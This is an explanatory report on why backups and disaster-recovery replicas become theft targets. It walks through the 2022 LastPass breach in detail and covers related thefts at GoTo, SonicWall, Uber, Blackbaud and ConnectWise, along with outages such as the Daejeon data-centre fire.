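# Backups and disaster-recovery replicas as theft targets, from the LastPass breach of 2022 onward

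## What are backups and disaster-recovery replicas, and why are they kept?

A backup is a copy of data from one point in time, kept so that an organisation can restore the data after a loss. A disaster-recovery replica is a second copy, usually at another site, which software keeps fully or nearly up to date so that work can move there if the main site fails. Most organisations that depend on computers keep one or the other, and large ones tend to keep both. The copies guard against fires, broken disks, mistaken deletions and attackers who destroy data or hold it to ransom. Each is also a full second set of the organisation's data, which makes it worth stealing. In 2022, for example, an intruder took customer data from the cloud backups of LastPass, a company that stores passwords for its customers.

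### Backups, snapshots and replicas

The production system is the live system that serves users. For a small bookseller with an online shop, it might be a website and one database of customers and orders, with two copies of the database kept in reserve. The backup is a copy of the whole database that a program makes at two every morning and stores in another city. The replica is a second database server, also in another city, that receives every change to the first within a second or so.

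At 11:40 one morning, an employee trying to clear out test data deletes the table of orders by mistake. The replica copies the deletion as it would a new order, and a second later the orders are missing from both servers. Both servers are working correctly, since nothing in a delete command marks it as a mistake. The backup still contains the orders as they stood at 2:00 that morning. The staff restore it, then re-enter or write off the orders from the nine hours and forty minutes since.

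If the server room had burned down at 11:40 instead, the replica would be the better copy. It has every order up to the last second or so, and the shop could point its website at it and reopen within minutes. Restoring from the backup would take hours and lose the morning's orders. Careful firms pay for both because neither can replace the other.

A snapshot is a stored image of a disk, a database or a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) at one moment. Many storage systems can take one in seconds because, instead of copying the whole disk, they preserve the old contents of each block only when something overwrites it. A snapshot from eleven o'clock would have cut the bookseller's loss to forty minutes. But this kind of snapshot depends on the same disks as the original, so a fire destroys both. It can serve as a backup once someone copies it to another site.

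Many databases also keep a running log of every change. If the bookseller has been saving that log somewhere safe, the staff can restore the two o'clock backup and replay the log up to 11:39, just before the mistake, recovering nearly everything. But the saved logs are also full of customers' data, so somebody has to store and guard them too.

### Recovery point and recovery time

Organisations plan their backups and replicas around two targets. The recovery point is how much recent data they can accept losing, measured in time. The recovery time is the longest that restoring may take.

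The recovery point depends mostly on how often a copy is made. If a backup starts every *T* hours and takes *C* hours to finish, the worst possible loss is close to *T* + *C*, because a failure just before one backup finishes leaves only the backup before it. A nightly backup that runs for two hours can therefore lose almost 26 hours of work. To reduce that to an hour or two, the bookseller needs hourly backups, and to reduce it to seconds, it needs a replica. It also has to keep old backups, because an error may go unnoticed for weeks, and by then every recent copy will contain it. Some of these old backups hold data that the production system no longer has.

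Recovery time depends on how much data has to move and what is already set up at the recovery site. A hundred terabytes takes about 22 hours over a link that sustains ten gigabits a second. The organisation also needs servers to run the software, the passwords and keys, and people who know how the parts fit together. An organisation that wants to recover within minutes has to prepare all of this in advance by keeping a second site with running machines and current data. That site has its own administrators, credentials and logs.

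Copies kept close together tend to fail together. A fire can destroy both the original and a copy in the next room, and a flood or power cut may also affect a copy across town. An organization needs more copies to meet a tight recovery point or recovery time, and it needs to keep some of them far away to guard against a large disaster.

### The Daejeon fire

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were replacing batteries at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre that runs much of the South Korean government's computing. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the fire took nearly 22 hours to put out and knocked 647 systems offline, including 436 public services such as the petition portal and the internet post office. According to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*, the fire destroyed 96 of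 these systems, and staff shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat.

Of the 96 destroyed systems, 95 had backups. The exception was G-Drive, a shared drive on which each public official could store up to 30 gigabytes of work files. Its 858 terabytes of files, which would fit on about thirty large hard drives, were lost.

The other 95 destroyed systems kept their data, but their services went down and took time to restore. Only 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server ready to take over, and only 19 had replicated storage, according to figures from the office of National Assembly member Yoon Kunyoung in Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server. The government announced on 30 December that everything was running again, 95 days after the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95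 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. By then the count of affected systems had risen to 709. An expert quoted in Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* argued that the government should already have required servers that synchronise in real time (replicas, in this report's terms) after an earlier incident in November 2023.

The recovery times the government has since required are an example of such targets. 한 (2026) reported in *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다*, for ZDNet Korea, that the interior ministry regraded some 15,000 state systems by how much their failure would hurt the public, after finding that some important ones had low grades at the time of the fire. Systems in the top grade must be back within an hour, those in the second within 3 to 12 hours, those in the third within one to five days, and those in the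 lowest within three weeks. An hour is too short to rebuild a system, so each top-grade system must have a twin that performs the same functions in a distant data centre.

Thirteen of the most important systems at Daejeon, including the resident register and the ambulance service's system, are to have full disaster recovery by the middle of 2027. For another 121, the ministry will replicate the data in real time to a centre in the city of Gongju by the same date, then add what is needed to run servers there by 2028. Spending on replication first is sensible because losing data is worse than restarting slowly. But until the servers can run, Gongju will hold a current copy of the data that needs guarding and cannot yet be used to run the services.

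### Regions, and the strikes in the Gulf

Many organisations now rent their storage from a cloud provider, and they can keep copies far apart by storing them in different regions. A region is a group of data centres in one area, which the provider runs largely independently of its other regions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, had 39 regions in March 2026, according to Chan's *Iran’s revenge* (2026). Each AWS region contains at least three separate sites, called availability zones, within 100 kilometres of one another. Each zone has one or more data centres.

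The 100 kilometres are a compromise between separating the copies and keeping them identical. A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a message to a site 100 kilometres away and back takes about one millisecond. A database can wait that long for a second site to confirm each change, which keeps copies in different zones exact. Between continents the wait would be tens of milliseconds or more for every change, so replicas in other regions usually run a little behind. A customer who wants a copy to survive a disaster affecting the whole area still has to keep one in another region.

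In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third drone landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. In the first days, Chan described the disruption as localised and limited, and reported that recovery in the Emirates was making progress. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. At the end of that month, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026), Amazon was telling customers to use remote backups to restore whatever they could not reach. On 15 September, Amazon gave up on recovering data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). The damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and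 exceeded what the region's redundancy could absorb.

Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, attributed the failure to simultaneous damage at several sites. Zones protect against accidents that strike one site at a time, but an attacker with drones can target several at once. Customers who had copies elsewhere fared much better. Most customers in the Emirates re-established themselves in other regions "by restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible", Amazon said, as quoted by Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. This is the provider's own account, but it fits the pattern of losses, which involved data stored in only one place.

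The two disasters are strong reasons to keep copies, and to keep them far from the originals. Neither involved a thief, so they don't show how much keeping copies weakens security.

### Fetching a file and reading it

In cloud storage, a backup usually sits in a bucket, a named container for files with its own access rules. The bookseller's backup program runs at two in the morning, when nobody is there to log in, so it uses an access key, a credential that lets a program call a cloud service. The program signs each request with the key. The service checks the signature and the key owner's permissions before accepting or returning a file. The signature does not show who is using the key, so a thief who copies it can fetch whatever the program could fetch, from anywhere, unless the bucket's rules prevent it.

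If the bookseller encrypted the backup before sending it, a thief who downloads it with the access key gets ciphertext. Turning that back into readable data requires the encryption key, a separate secret value, so the thief needs both keys to read the backup.

In many set-ups, though, the cloud service encrypts the files with a key it manages for the customer, and decrypts them for any caller with the right permissions. This protects against someone who steals a disk from the data centre. It does much less against someone with a stolen access key, because permission to fetch a file may also let that person read it. Knowing that backups were encrypted is therefore of little use without knowing about key custody, meaning who or what holds the encryption key and what must happen before anyone can use it.

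If a fire destroys both the original data and the only copy of the encryption key, the distant backup can't be read. So organisations keep spare copies of their keys, preferably somewhere that neither the fire nor a thief who has found the backup can reach.

### More copies, more places to steal from

Each extra copy of an organisation's data makes permanent loss less likely, since every copy would have to be lost, but it also adds a place from which the data can be stolen. The measures that make a copy more useful in a disaster (keeping it far away, giving it separate staff and its own keys, and having it ready to start at once) often make it harder to monitor.

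Copies differ in how much they protect against data loss and how much they add to the risk from theft. An encrypted backup is of little use to a thief if its key is kept well apart from it. A replica that shares an administrator password with the production system protects less than it seems to, because an attacker with that password can delete both. The harm from a theft also depends on what the owner can do afterwards. For example, a bank can cancel stolen card numbers, and a firm can change its passwords.

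That remedy does not exist for advanced AI models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run the model. The developer cannot change or revoke a stolen copy.

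## What happened at LastPass in 2022?

LastPass makes a password manager that keeps each customer's usernames, passwords and private notes in an encrypted file called a vault. In August and September 2022, an intruder copied backups of those vaults, and a database of customer accounts, from storage that LastPass rented from Amazon Web Services. The intruder did this without entering the production system.

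The fullest account is in the *Penalty Notice* (2025) that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued when it fined LastPass's British subsidiary. Most of the facts in it come from letters LastPass's lawyers wrote to the regulator, so on many points it gives the company's own version, though LastPass had a legal duty to cooperate. LastPass had not identified the intruder when it finished its investigation in March 2023, and the Commissioner acknowledged that there may have been more than one.

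### A backup that took three keys to read

LastPass ran its production system in physical data centres and routinely copied the main database, including customers' vaults, to buckets in S3, Amazon's file storage service. LastPass's chief executive told customers that this storage was physically separate from the production system (Toubba, 2022, *Notice of Security Incident*). The separation did little to prevent theft, because anyone with the right keys could download the files from Amazon.

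The vaults had two layers of encryption. For the inner layer, LastPass's program encrypts the passwords and notes on the customer's device, using a key that it derives from the customer's master password. LastPass never receives the master password or the key, and calls this "zero knowledge" encryption. The outer layer covered the whole backup, including account details that had no inner layer, and LastPass held the key to it.

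For the outer layer, LastPass used an S3 option in which the customer supplies the encryption key. Whoever stores or fetches a file must send the key with the request. Amazon's servers use it to encrypt or decrypt that file and then discard the key, so a thief who has only an access key cannot fetch the files. This protects the files better than leaving the encryption key with the cloud service.

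Anyone who wanted to read the backup needed three secrets:

- the access key to LastPass's storage at Amazon;
- the storage key, which decrypted the files, and which LastPass kept only in encrypted form;
- the unlocking key, which turned the encrypted storage key back into a usable one.

The encrypted storage key was in a source code repository, where developers share programs and configuration files. LastPass set up its servers with an automation tool, and a module of that tool encrypted the secrets the code relied on. Four senior employees kept the unlocking key in their work vaults in LastPass's own product. At least one of those vaults also contained the access key.

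So the three secrets were in only two places, and a thief who could read the right repository and one of the four vaults had all three. Downloads did not require a second person's approval.

### The developer's laptop

The intruder got into the code first. They took control of a software developer's work laptop on 8 August, according to the timeline in Cybersecurity Dive. The developer was based in Europe, according to the regulator's press statement (ICO, 2025). LastPass could not establish how the break-in happened. The intruder had tampered with the laptop's security software and covered their tracks, and an operating system upgrade that happened to run in the same few days overwrote many of the logs.

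The developer's account required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. The intruder let the developer complete this check, then used the resulting connection to reach the development environment, where LastPass's programmers wrote and tested code. A commercial VPN service hid where the intruder's traffic came from. The intruder copied 14 of the environment's roughly 200 repositories, along with technical documents.

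The development environment held no customer data, but some of the stolen code contained passwords and other credentials in plain text. It also contained "some encrypted credentials used for production capabilities such as backup", according to a LastPass incident page quoted by The Stack. The storage key was one of these encrypted credentials.

LastPass noticed the intrusion quickly through GuardDuty, an Amazon service that watches a customer's cloud accounts for unusual activity. On 11 August, GuardDuty raised an alert because the developer's account had tried to change access permissions without authorization. LastPass's monitoring staff could not find an innocent explanation and asked other teams for help. The company opened a formal investigation on 12 August and hired the security firm Mandiant the next day.

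At this point the intruder had an encrypted storage key and no means of using it.

### The engineer's home computer

On the day LastPass opened its investigation, the intruder broke into the home computer of a senior DevOps engineer (someone who looks after the systems that software runs on) in the United States. The engineer was one of the four employees who held the unlocking key. According to *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (Toubba, 2023), the intruder had used material from the development environment to help choose the target.

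The intruder got in through Plex, a program for streaming one's own films and music, which the engineer used privately. The installed version had a security flaw, public since 2020, that let an outsider run commands on the machine. LastPass later confirmed to a journalist that the engineer had not updated the software, according to *LastPass breach update* (2023), a critical analysis of the company's statements. Exploiting the flaw also required administrator access to the Plex server. According to the Commissioner, the intruder entered through the engineer's Plex account, but it is unclear how the intruder got control of it.

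Once on the computer, the intruder installed a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, and waited for the engineer to enter a master password. LastPass gave its employees a work account and a free personal account, and the engineer had linked the two, as was common among employees, so that one master password opened both vaults.

The master password alone should not have been enough, because LastPass also asked for a one-time code. But websites often let users mark a computer as trusted, then store a small file called a cookie in the browser so that users don't have to enter a code again. The intruder copied one of these cookies and used it to log in to LastPass from another machine without a code.

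The intruder then exported the contents of the work vault and its shared folders. According to LastPass, as quoted by Computer Weekly, these included notes with "access and decryption keys needed to access the AWS S3 LastPass production backups". The intruder used the unlocking key to decrypt the storage key taken from the repository, signed requests to Amazon with the access key, and included the storage key in them. Amazon's servers decrypted the backups and returned them, so the intruder did not have to break any encryption.

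### The keys LastPass changed and the one it left

After a theft of code, a company has to work out which secrets the thief may have and replace (or "rotate") them. LastPass drew up an inventory and began with the credentials that the stolen repositories contained in plain text, which anyone could use immediately. Between 16 and 18 August it also replaced its Amazon access keys, even though those had not been in the repositories. It did not at first replace the storage key. The stolen copy of that key was encrypted, and as far as LastPass knew, the intruder had not reached the place where the decryption key was kept.

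Each part of this reasoning was sound. Plain-text credentials were the urgent problem, and an encrypted key is useless without the key that decrypts it. But the storage key's safety now depended entirely on four vaults, and someone had just stolen documents showing how the company's systems worked and would have known what they still needed. LastPass did not check whether any of the four vaults' users had typed a master password into a compromised computer, or at least did not discover that one already had.

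On 20 August, two days after LastPass finished replacing the access keys, the intruder exported the engineer's vault. The intruder kept copying data for another month, so the vault must have contained the new keys.

The storage key was the better one to change. With this type of encryption, a new key protects only files written after the change, unless the owner also re-encrypts the older ones. The five vault backups that the intruder copied were dated 20, 30 and 31 August and 8 and 16 September, all after LastPass rotated the access keys. If LastPass had replaced the storage key at the same time, the stolen one would not have opened any of them. The intruder would also have had to find the new storage key, after losing access to the development environment where the old one had been. That might have been possible, given what else was in the engineer's vault, but it would have required another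 step, with another chance of being caught.

LastPass eventually replaced the storage key. It had decided to destroy the development environment and build a new one, which took six weeks, and during the move it re-encrypted its stored secrets under new keys. The Commissioner gave no date for the change. Six weeks from mid-August runs to late September, and the copying stopped on 22 September, so the new key may have ended it. However, nobody involved has drawn that connection, and the intruder remained active in the cloud storage for another month.

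### Dates that do not agree

The published accounts give different dates for several of these events, partly because they count different things.

| Event | ICO | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| First alert about the development environment | 11 August | 12 August (Cybersecurity Dive) |
| Intruder opens the engineer's work vault | 12 August in one passage; 19, 20 and 22 August in another | Not dated |
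| Copying of the customer account database | Within 19 August to 22 September | 14 August (Cybersecurity Dive) |
| Copying of the vault backups | Within 19 August to 22 September | 8 to 22 September (LastPass, quoted by Alberta's regulator) |
| LastPass's security team learns of the October alerts | 2 November | 2 November (Alberta's regulator) |

The regulator in the last two rows is the information and privacy commissioner of Alberta, Canada, whose findings are in Alberta OIPC's *Breach Notification Decision* (2023). The decision's dates for the vault backups come from a notice LastPass published in March 2023. These dates fall within the British regulator's longer period, which is based on Amazon's logs and covers the account database as well as the vaults.

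The date of 14 August is harder to explain. If the intruder copied the customer database then, they already had working keys two days before LastPass started changing the access keys. That would agree with the passage in which the Commissioner dated the first entry to the engineer's vault to 12 August. The visits of 19, 20 and 22 August would then look like a return for the new keys after the old ones stopped working, which would mean the change briefly locked the intruder out. This reconstruction conflicts with the Commissioner's statement that the copying began on 19 August.

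### Four months from the first copy to confirmation

LastPass did not know about the copying while it was happening. The intruder was using the credentials of an engineer whose job included working with the backups. Cybersecurity Dive reported that investigators later said they could not distinguish the intruder's activity from the engineer's.

On 15 September, LastPass announced that it had completed its investigation. Toubba told customers that the intruder had been active for four days in August, that the company had contained the incident, and that there was no evidence of later activity. One of the five stolen vault backups is dated 16 September.

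The alert that eventually exposed the theft came on 15 October, and another followed on 22 October. As in August, GuardDuty flagged the intruder's attempt to do something outside the account's normal activity. The downloads themselves had triggered no reported alert.

The monitoring staff who received the first October alert could not confirm that the activity was legitimate, so they followed procedure and emailed a list of the people in charge of LastPass's Amazon infrastructure. Everyone on the list worked for GoTo, which makes remote-access and communication software, except for one LastPass director of software development. LastPass and GoTo had been one business until the end of 2021, when their owner split them into separate companies under a common parent, and in late 2022 they still shared a cloud storage service. (The intruder took GoTo's backups too.) The GoTo staff and the LastPass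 director misunderstood one another about who was supposed to investigate. LastPass's security operations team heard about the alerts on 2 November, 18 days after the first.

Even an instant response to the mishandled mailing-list alert on 15 October would not have saved the data, because the copying had stopped 23 days earlier, on 22 September. It could have removed the intruder sooner, since the activity in the cloud storage continued until 26 October, and it could have given customers an earlier warning.

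After 2 November, LastPass took almost four more weeks to conclude that the intruder might have reached personal data. It reached that conclusion on 27 November and reported the breach to the British regulator on 30 November, within the legal limit of 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach. The Commissioner accepted that the 72 hours began on 27 November. On 15 December, information from Amazon confirmed that the intruder had copied the backup database. LastPass told the public on 22 December that the stolen files included vault backups. By the company's own dates, the intruder had started taking them 15 weeks earlier.

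Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner ruled that the emails LastPass sent to customers on 30 November and 22 December 2022 lacked details required by provincial law, such as a description of the personal information involved. Only the notice of 1 March 2023 included everything the law required.

### What the intruder took

In the UK the breach affected 1,631,410 customers with personal or family accounts. The intruder obtained the email addresses of all of them in readable form, together with the internet addresses of the devices they used. For smaller numbers there was more:

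| Data | UK customers affected | Readable by the intruder? |
|---|---|---|
| Email and device internet addresses | 1,631,410 | Yes |
| Telephone numbers | 248,407 | Yes |
| Names | 159,809 | Yes |
| Postal addresses | 118,103 | Yes |
| Vault contents, such as passwords and notes | 1,216,107 | No, except website addresses |

These figures leave out people whose British employers bought LastPass for them, because the regulator did not investigate that part of the service. The worldwide total must be much larger, as Alberta alone had about 128,000 affected residents.

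The last row is an exception because LastPass was designed to encrypt saved usernames and passwords on the customer's device, but not website addresses. The addresses had only the outer layer of encryption, so the intruder could read them once the storage key worked. A list of websites where someone has an account can show where that person banks or which clinic they use, and a fraudster can use it to choose which company to impersonate. Alberta OIPC included embarrassment and damage to relationships among the possible harms.

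The intruder also took a backup of the database behind LastPass's multi-factor authentication. It contained the seeds, the secret values an authenticator app uses to calculate one-time codes. LastPass had encrypted this database and kept the decryption key separately, but Toubba acknowledged that the key was among the secrets the intruder had stolen.

The same database held part of the secret that protected the vaults of business customers whose employees signed in through their employer's own login system. In December LastPass had told these customers that the intruder did not have the key fragments and that they did not need to do anything. In March it said that one of the two fragments had been stolen. *LastPass breach update* harshly criticizes this reversal, because the other fragment was the same for everyone in a company and any employee could obtain it. An intruder who compromised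 one employee could then open all of that company's vaults.

Some former customers were also affected. A LastPass spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that people who had deleted their accounts before 21 June were not affected. The oldest stolen vault backup was dated 20 August, 60 days later. The spokesperson did not explain the gap, but LastPass apparently kept data from closed accounts for that period in case of mistakes. Someone who left the service in July and thought their data was gone may have had their vault stolen in September.

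The intruder could not decrypt the vaults' inner layer at the time of the theft, because they had none of the master passwords. But they could take as long as they liked to guess weak ones, and US investigators have since linked some cryptocurrency thefts to the stolen vaults. LastPass told Krebs on Security (2025) that it knew of no conclusive evidence for this link.

### What the regulator faulted

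The Commissioner found that LastPass had broken the security requirements of UK data protection law by letting senior employees open their work vaults from personal devices and by letting employees link their work and personal accounts.

LastPass replied that it did have controls on personal devices. To enter the internal network from outside, an employee needed a company laptop, the company's VPN software and multi-factor authentication. Employees who wanted work email on their own phones had to enrol them in a system that let LastPass wipe company data remotely. But the more valuable secrets, the keys to the backup, were in work vaults that were not on the internal network. LastPass's product is a web service, so an employee could open a vault in the browser of any computer.

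The Commissioner relied on guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warns firms that when staff reach company data through a browser on their own computers, "there are no technical controls that you can reliably enforce" to prevent data loss. He thought LastPass should at least have required the few employees with access to the backup's keys to use only company machines with approved software. He conceded that the theft would still have been possible, since the developer's laptop in the first break-in was a company machine.

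The finding on linked accounts seems weaker as an explanation of what happened. In its advice on password managers, the Security Centre says that work passwords should not be accessible from a home vault. If LastPass had followed this advice, the intruder would have had to wait for the engineer to type a separate work password. But the engineer used that computer to open the work vault, so the wait might have been short, and the Commissioner accepted that separate passwords would not necessarily have stopped the intruder. In May 2023, LastPass banned its own employees from linking accounts, but it still lets business customers recommend or even require that their staff do so.

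The Commissioner accepted several of LastPass's arguments. He agreed that the two break-ins came so close together that LastPass had little time to use what it learned from one to prevent the other, and that the attack was sophisticated and highly targeted. That description fits the planning and concealment better than the method of entry, which was an old flaw in a home media program. He also gave LastPass credit for the inner layer of encryption. Because the intruder could not read the vaults' protected contents, the Commissioner left the theft of the 1.2 million vaults out of his assessment of how serious the infringements were. He found no evidence of financial or other material harm to customers and put the infringements in the lowest band of seriousness.

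Alberta's OIPC had judged the same facts more severely two years earlier. It counted the encrypted vaults as part of the risk to customers. It reasoned that the intruder could keep the vaults and try to decrypt them at any time, so a lack of misuse so far was no reassurance about the future.

The British penalty was £1,228,283. The Commissioner had proposed £2,696,745 in May 2025, but set the final amount at less than half of that after LastPass argued its case in writing and at a hearing. The legal maximum was 4% of worldwide turnover. LastPass wanted him to count only its own turnover, but he used that of the parent group, which includes GoTo. He started at 5% of the maximum and reduced that by 30%, because the full amount would have been disproportionate given the protections LastPass had in place and the improvements it had made since. The final sum is about 75 pence per affected British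 customer and roughly 8.5% of the UK subsidiary's 2023 turnover.

Neither of the two infringements concerns the backup itself. The Commissioner described how LastPass stored the backup, why it left the storage key unchanged in August and how the October alert went astray, but he did not find that any of this broke the law. He mentioned the mailing list again only to note that LastPass had since added its wider security team to it. He confined his findings to the two practices that had let the intruder into the engineer's vault, so the lack of a finding on the backup does not amount to approval. The decision therefore sets no standard for how long a company may keep using a storage key after a thief has taken an encrypted copy, or for how many of a backup's keys one employee may hold.

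## Which other intrusions have gone after backups, and why?

Thieves have stolen backups both before and since the LastPass breach. Known victims include LastPass's sister company GoTo and customers of the firewall maker SonicWall.

Other intruders have targeted the software that makes the copies rather than the copies themselves. A backup program needs permission to read an organisation's live data, so anyone who steals its login credential can read that data too. Intruders have done this to customers of two backup companies, ConnectWise and Commvault, and have used a flaw in a Dell replication product to get into other companies' networks.

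### Uber and Blackbaud

In the autumn of 2016, intruders got into Uber's private code repositories with passwords that its engineers had also used elsewhere. The US Federal Trade Commission described what followed in its revised 2018 complaint against Uber. The intruders found a plain-text Amazon access key in the code and used it to download 16 files. The files contained the names and email addresses of 25.6 million riders and drivers in the US, and the names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Nearly all of this data came from unencrypted database backups, and Uber had collected it before July 2015. Uber found out when one of the intruders wrote to demand money. It paid $100,000 and did not tell the public for a year.

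Blackbaud sells software that charities, schools and hospitals use to track donors. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, an intruder logged in with one customer's username and password in February 2020 and moved from there into other customers' data. The intruder went unnoticed for more than three months, until an employee saw a suspicious login on a backup server. Blackbaud paid 24 bitcoin for the intruder's promise to delete the data, but had no way to check that the intruder did so. Some of the data belonged to organisations that had stopped being customers years earlier, because Blackbaud had not enforced its own rules on how long to keep it.

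According to the FTC's account of the Uber theft, the intruders found a key and took the files it gave them access to. They may not have cared that the files were backups.

### GoTo's backups and one of their keys

On 30 November 2022, GoTo's chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, wrote that the company had detected unusual activity in its development environment and a third-party cloud storage service, according to TechTarget. 9to5Mac recalled that the low-key announcement gave the impression that the intruder had reached only GoTo's own data.

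Eight weeks later GoTo corrected that impression, disclosing that the intruder had copied encrypted backups for five products: Central, Pro, join.me, Hamachi and RemotelyAnywhere. In a statement quoted in Sophos' *GoTo admits customer cloud backups stolen together with decryption key*, GoTo said it also had evidence that the intruder had taken an encryption key for "a portion" of the backups. GoTo did not make clear which products' data the key exposed.

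The stolen GoTo backups could include usernames, passwords, some multi-factor authentication settings, and product and licensing details, according to The Record's *GoTo says hackers stole encrypted backups during November cyberattack*. GoTo had salted and hashed the passwords, so it kept only the result of a one-way calculation on each password combined with random data. A thief has to guess a password and run the same calculation to check the guess. For Central and Pro, the data also covered how customers had deployed the software. Both products let users control computers remotely, so a working login could be worth much more to a thief than the other account details.

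The intruder did not copy the encrypted databases of two other products, Rescue and GoToMyPC, but the breach affected the multi-factor settings of a small subset of their users.

GoTo's notices are vague about how the intruder got in. Sophos thought the first one suggested a single break-in that reached the development network and the cloud storage at about the same time. LastPass's intruder went through the development environment first. But the two companies still shared their cloud storage, so the most natural reading is that the same intruder took both sets of backups, and that GoTo lost its data partly because it had not finished separating from LastPass. The known harm to GoTo's customers is modest. The company made affected users change their passwords and set up multi-factor authentication again.

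### SonicWall's store of firewall settings

A firewall controls which traffic may pass between an organisation's network and the internet. Its settings can take weeks to get right, so owners often keep a copy to load onto a new device if the old one breaks. SonicWall offered to store these copies in customers' online MySonicWall accounts.

In early September 2025, the company noticed suspicious downloads of the backup files. In a notice revised on 17 September, SonicWall (2025) said that the incident affected under 5% of firewalls, that the credentials in the files were encrypted, and that it knew of no leaks. It said the intruder had used brute force, trying large numbers of guesses. In October it said that the intruder had accessed the files of every customer who had used the service.

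The first figure is a share of all SonicWall firewalls, while the second covers only customers who had stored a backup in the cloud. SonicWall did not say how many customers that was. Administrators who had cloud backups but were outside the original 5% had little reason to change their passwords in September. Three weeks later, they learned that their files had already been stolen.

SonicWall's closing statement, *Cloud Backup Security Incident Investigation Complete and Strengthened Cyber Resilience*, gave the findings of Mandiant, which LastPass had also hired. Mandiant found that a state-sponsored actor had used an API call, a request from one program to another, to fetch the backup files from one cloud environment. SonicWall did not name the state. It said the intruder had not reached its source code, its other systems or any customer's network.

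The files were valuable even with the passwords encrypted, because a firewall's settings show which services an organisation exposes to the internet and how its network is laid out. Without the files, a spy would have had to scan or break into each firewall separately to learn this, risking discovery each time. SonicWall warned that attackers could use the files for targeted attacks, as SecurityWeek reported, and told affected customers to reset all their passwords.

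### Did the SonicWall theft lead to other attacks?

SonicWall firewalls were already under heavy attack in 2025, so it is hard to trace any one break-in to the stolen backup files. In October, the security company Huntress saw intruders log in to more than 100 accounts on SonicWall devices at 16 of its customers. The intruders seemed to have valid passwords, since they did not need to guess. They could have obtained these by decrypting the backups, but stolen passwords have many other sources, and Huntress said it had no evidence linking the logins to the theft. SonicWall denied any connection between the theft and a separate run of attacks on firewalls by Akira, a ransomware group.

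The most serious claim comes from Marquis Software Solutions, a Texas company that serves banks. Intruders entered its network on 14 August 2025 through a SonicWall firewall and deployed ransomware. Today's General Counsel reports in *Marquis Ransomware Attack Spurs Litigation Against SonicWall, Class Actions* that they stole data on 672,075 people, including Social Security numbers and account details, and disrupted operations at 74 banks.

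At first the likely cause seemed to be a flaw that Marquis had failed to patch. In January 2026 Marquis rejected this and blamed the backup service, saying that it had fully updated the firewall and turned on multi-factor authentication. It sued in a federal court in Texas the following month, according to *Marquis sues firewall provider SonicWall* (Whittaker, 2026). Marquis claims that the attackers used settings stolen from SonicWall, including emergency passcodes, according to SC Media's *Marquis takes legal action against SonicWall over ransomware intrusion*. Such passcodes let administrators log in if they lose the phone that generates their login codes, so they would explain how an intruder got past multi-factor authentication.

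The dates are consistent with this but do not prove it. The attack on Marquis came about three weeks before SonicWall noticed the downloads, so the files would have to have been stolen before then. Marquis alleges that a change to SonicWall's code in February 2025 created the security gap, according to teiss' *Marquis Software Solutions sues SonicWall over ransomware breach impacting 74 US banks*. If so, a thief would have had six months to take the files before the attack.

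The identity of the attackers is a bigger problem for Marquis's claim. SonicWall blames a state for taking its backups, but criminals who want money carry out most ransomware attacks. Both accounts could be true if the state's hackers turned to extortion or passed the files on, or if a second intruder found the same gap. Today's General Counsel reported that Mandiant had linked the attack on Marquis to a state-sponsored group, which would remove the problem, but the report appears to confuse that attack with Mandiant's finding about SonicWall. Marquis's claim therefore remains an allegation, and no other victim has publicly shown that an intruder got in with the stolen settings.

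### ConnectWise: one credential for every customer

Suppose the bookseller keeps its email and documents in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office service, and pays a local IT company to look after them. The IT company installs ConnectWise Cloud Backup, formerly called SkyKick. During installation, an administrator agrees to let the program read every mailbox, file and chat, and write to them so that it can restore deleted emails. Microsoft records this consent in the bookseller's tenant, its own separate area of Microsoft 365.

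To make a backup, the program has to prove to Microsoft that it is the one the bookseller approved, using a credential that ConnectWise keeps in its own tenant. Microsoft checks the credential, looks up the consent and issues a token, a temporary pass that the program attaches to its requests. The bookseller never sees the credential, which also works for every other customer that has approved the program. Because no person signs in, there is nobody to ask for a second proof of identity.

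Heaton (2026), in *Your backup tool can read every mailbox. This week someone else did*, argued that such wide access is not a flaw, because a backup program must read data to copy it. That justifies read access, but giving a single credential both read and write access for all customers was a choice, and it made the credential extremely valuable.

Someone stole the credential for ConnectWise's backup program. Between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC on 15 October 2026, token requests under the program's identity came from an address at a commercial hosting company, whereas ConnectWise's real traffic came from inside Microsoft's cloud. *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (IntelFusions, 2026) reports that the requests went from one tenant to the next a few seconds apart, which Huntress took to be a script working through a list. On the two previous days, the same address had tried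 common passwords on accounts at four law firms and locked two of them, without getting in.

Two and a half hours before the first of those requests, a related ConnectWise program in one customer's tenant gave itself the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Microsoft 365. It then added new passwords, valid until 2028, to two other programs: a tool that IT companies use to manage their customers, and Huntress's own security product. This took about five minutes. Anyone holding those passwords could get back in even after ConnectWise had replaced the stolen credential. Huntress could not tie this to the later sign-ins because the log did not record where the activity came from.

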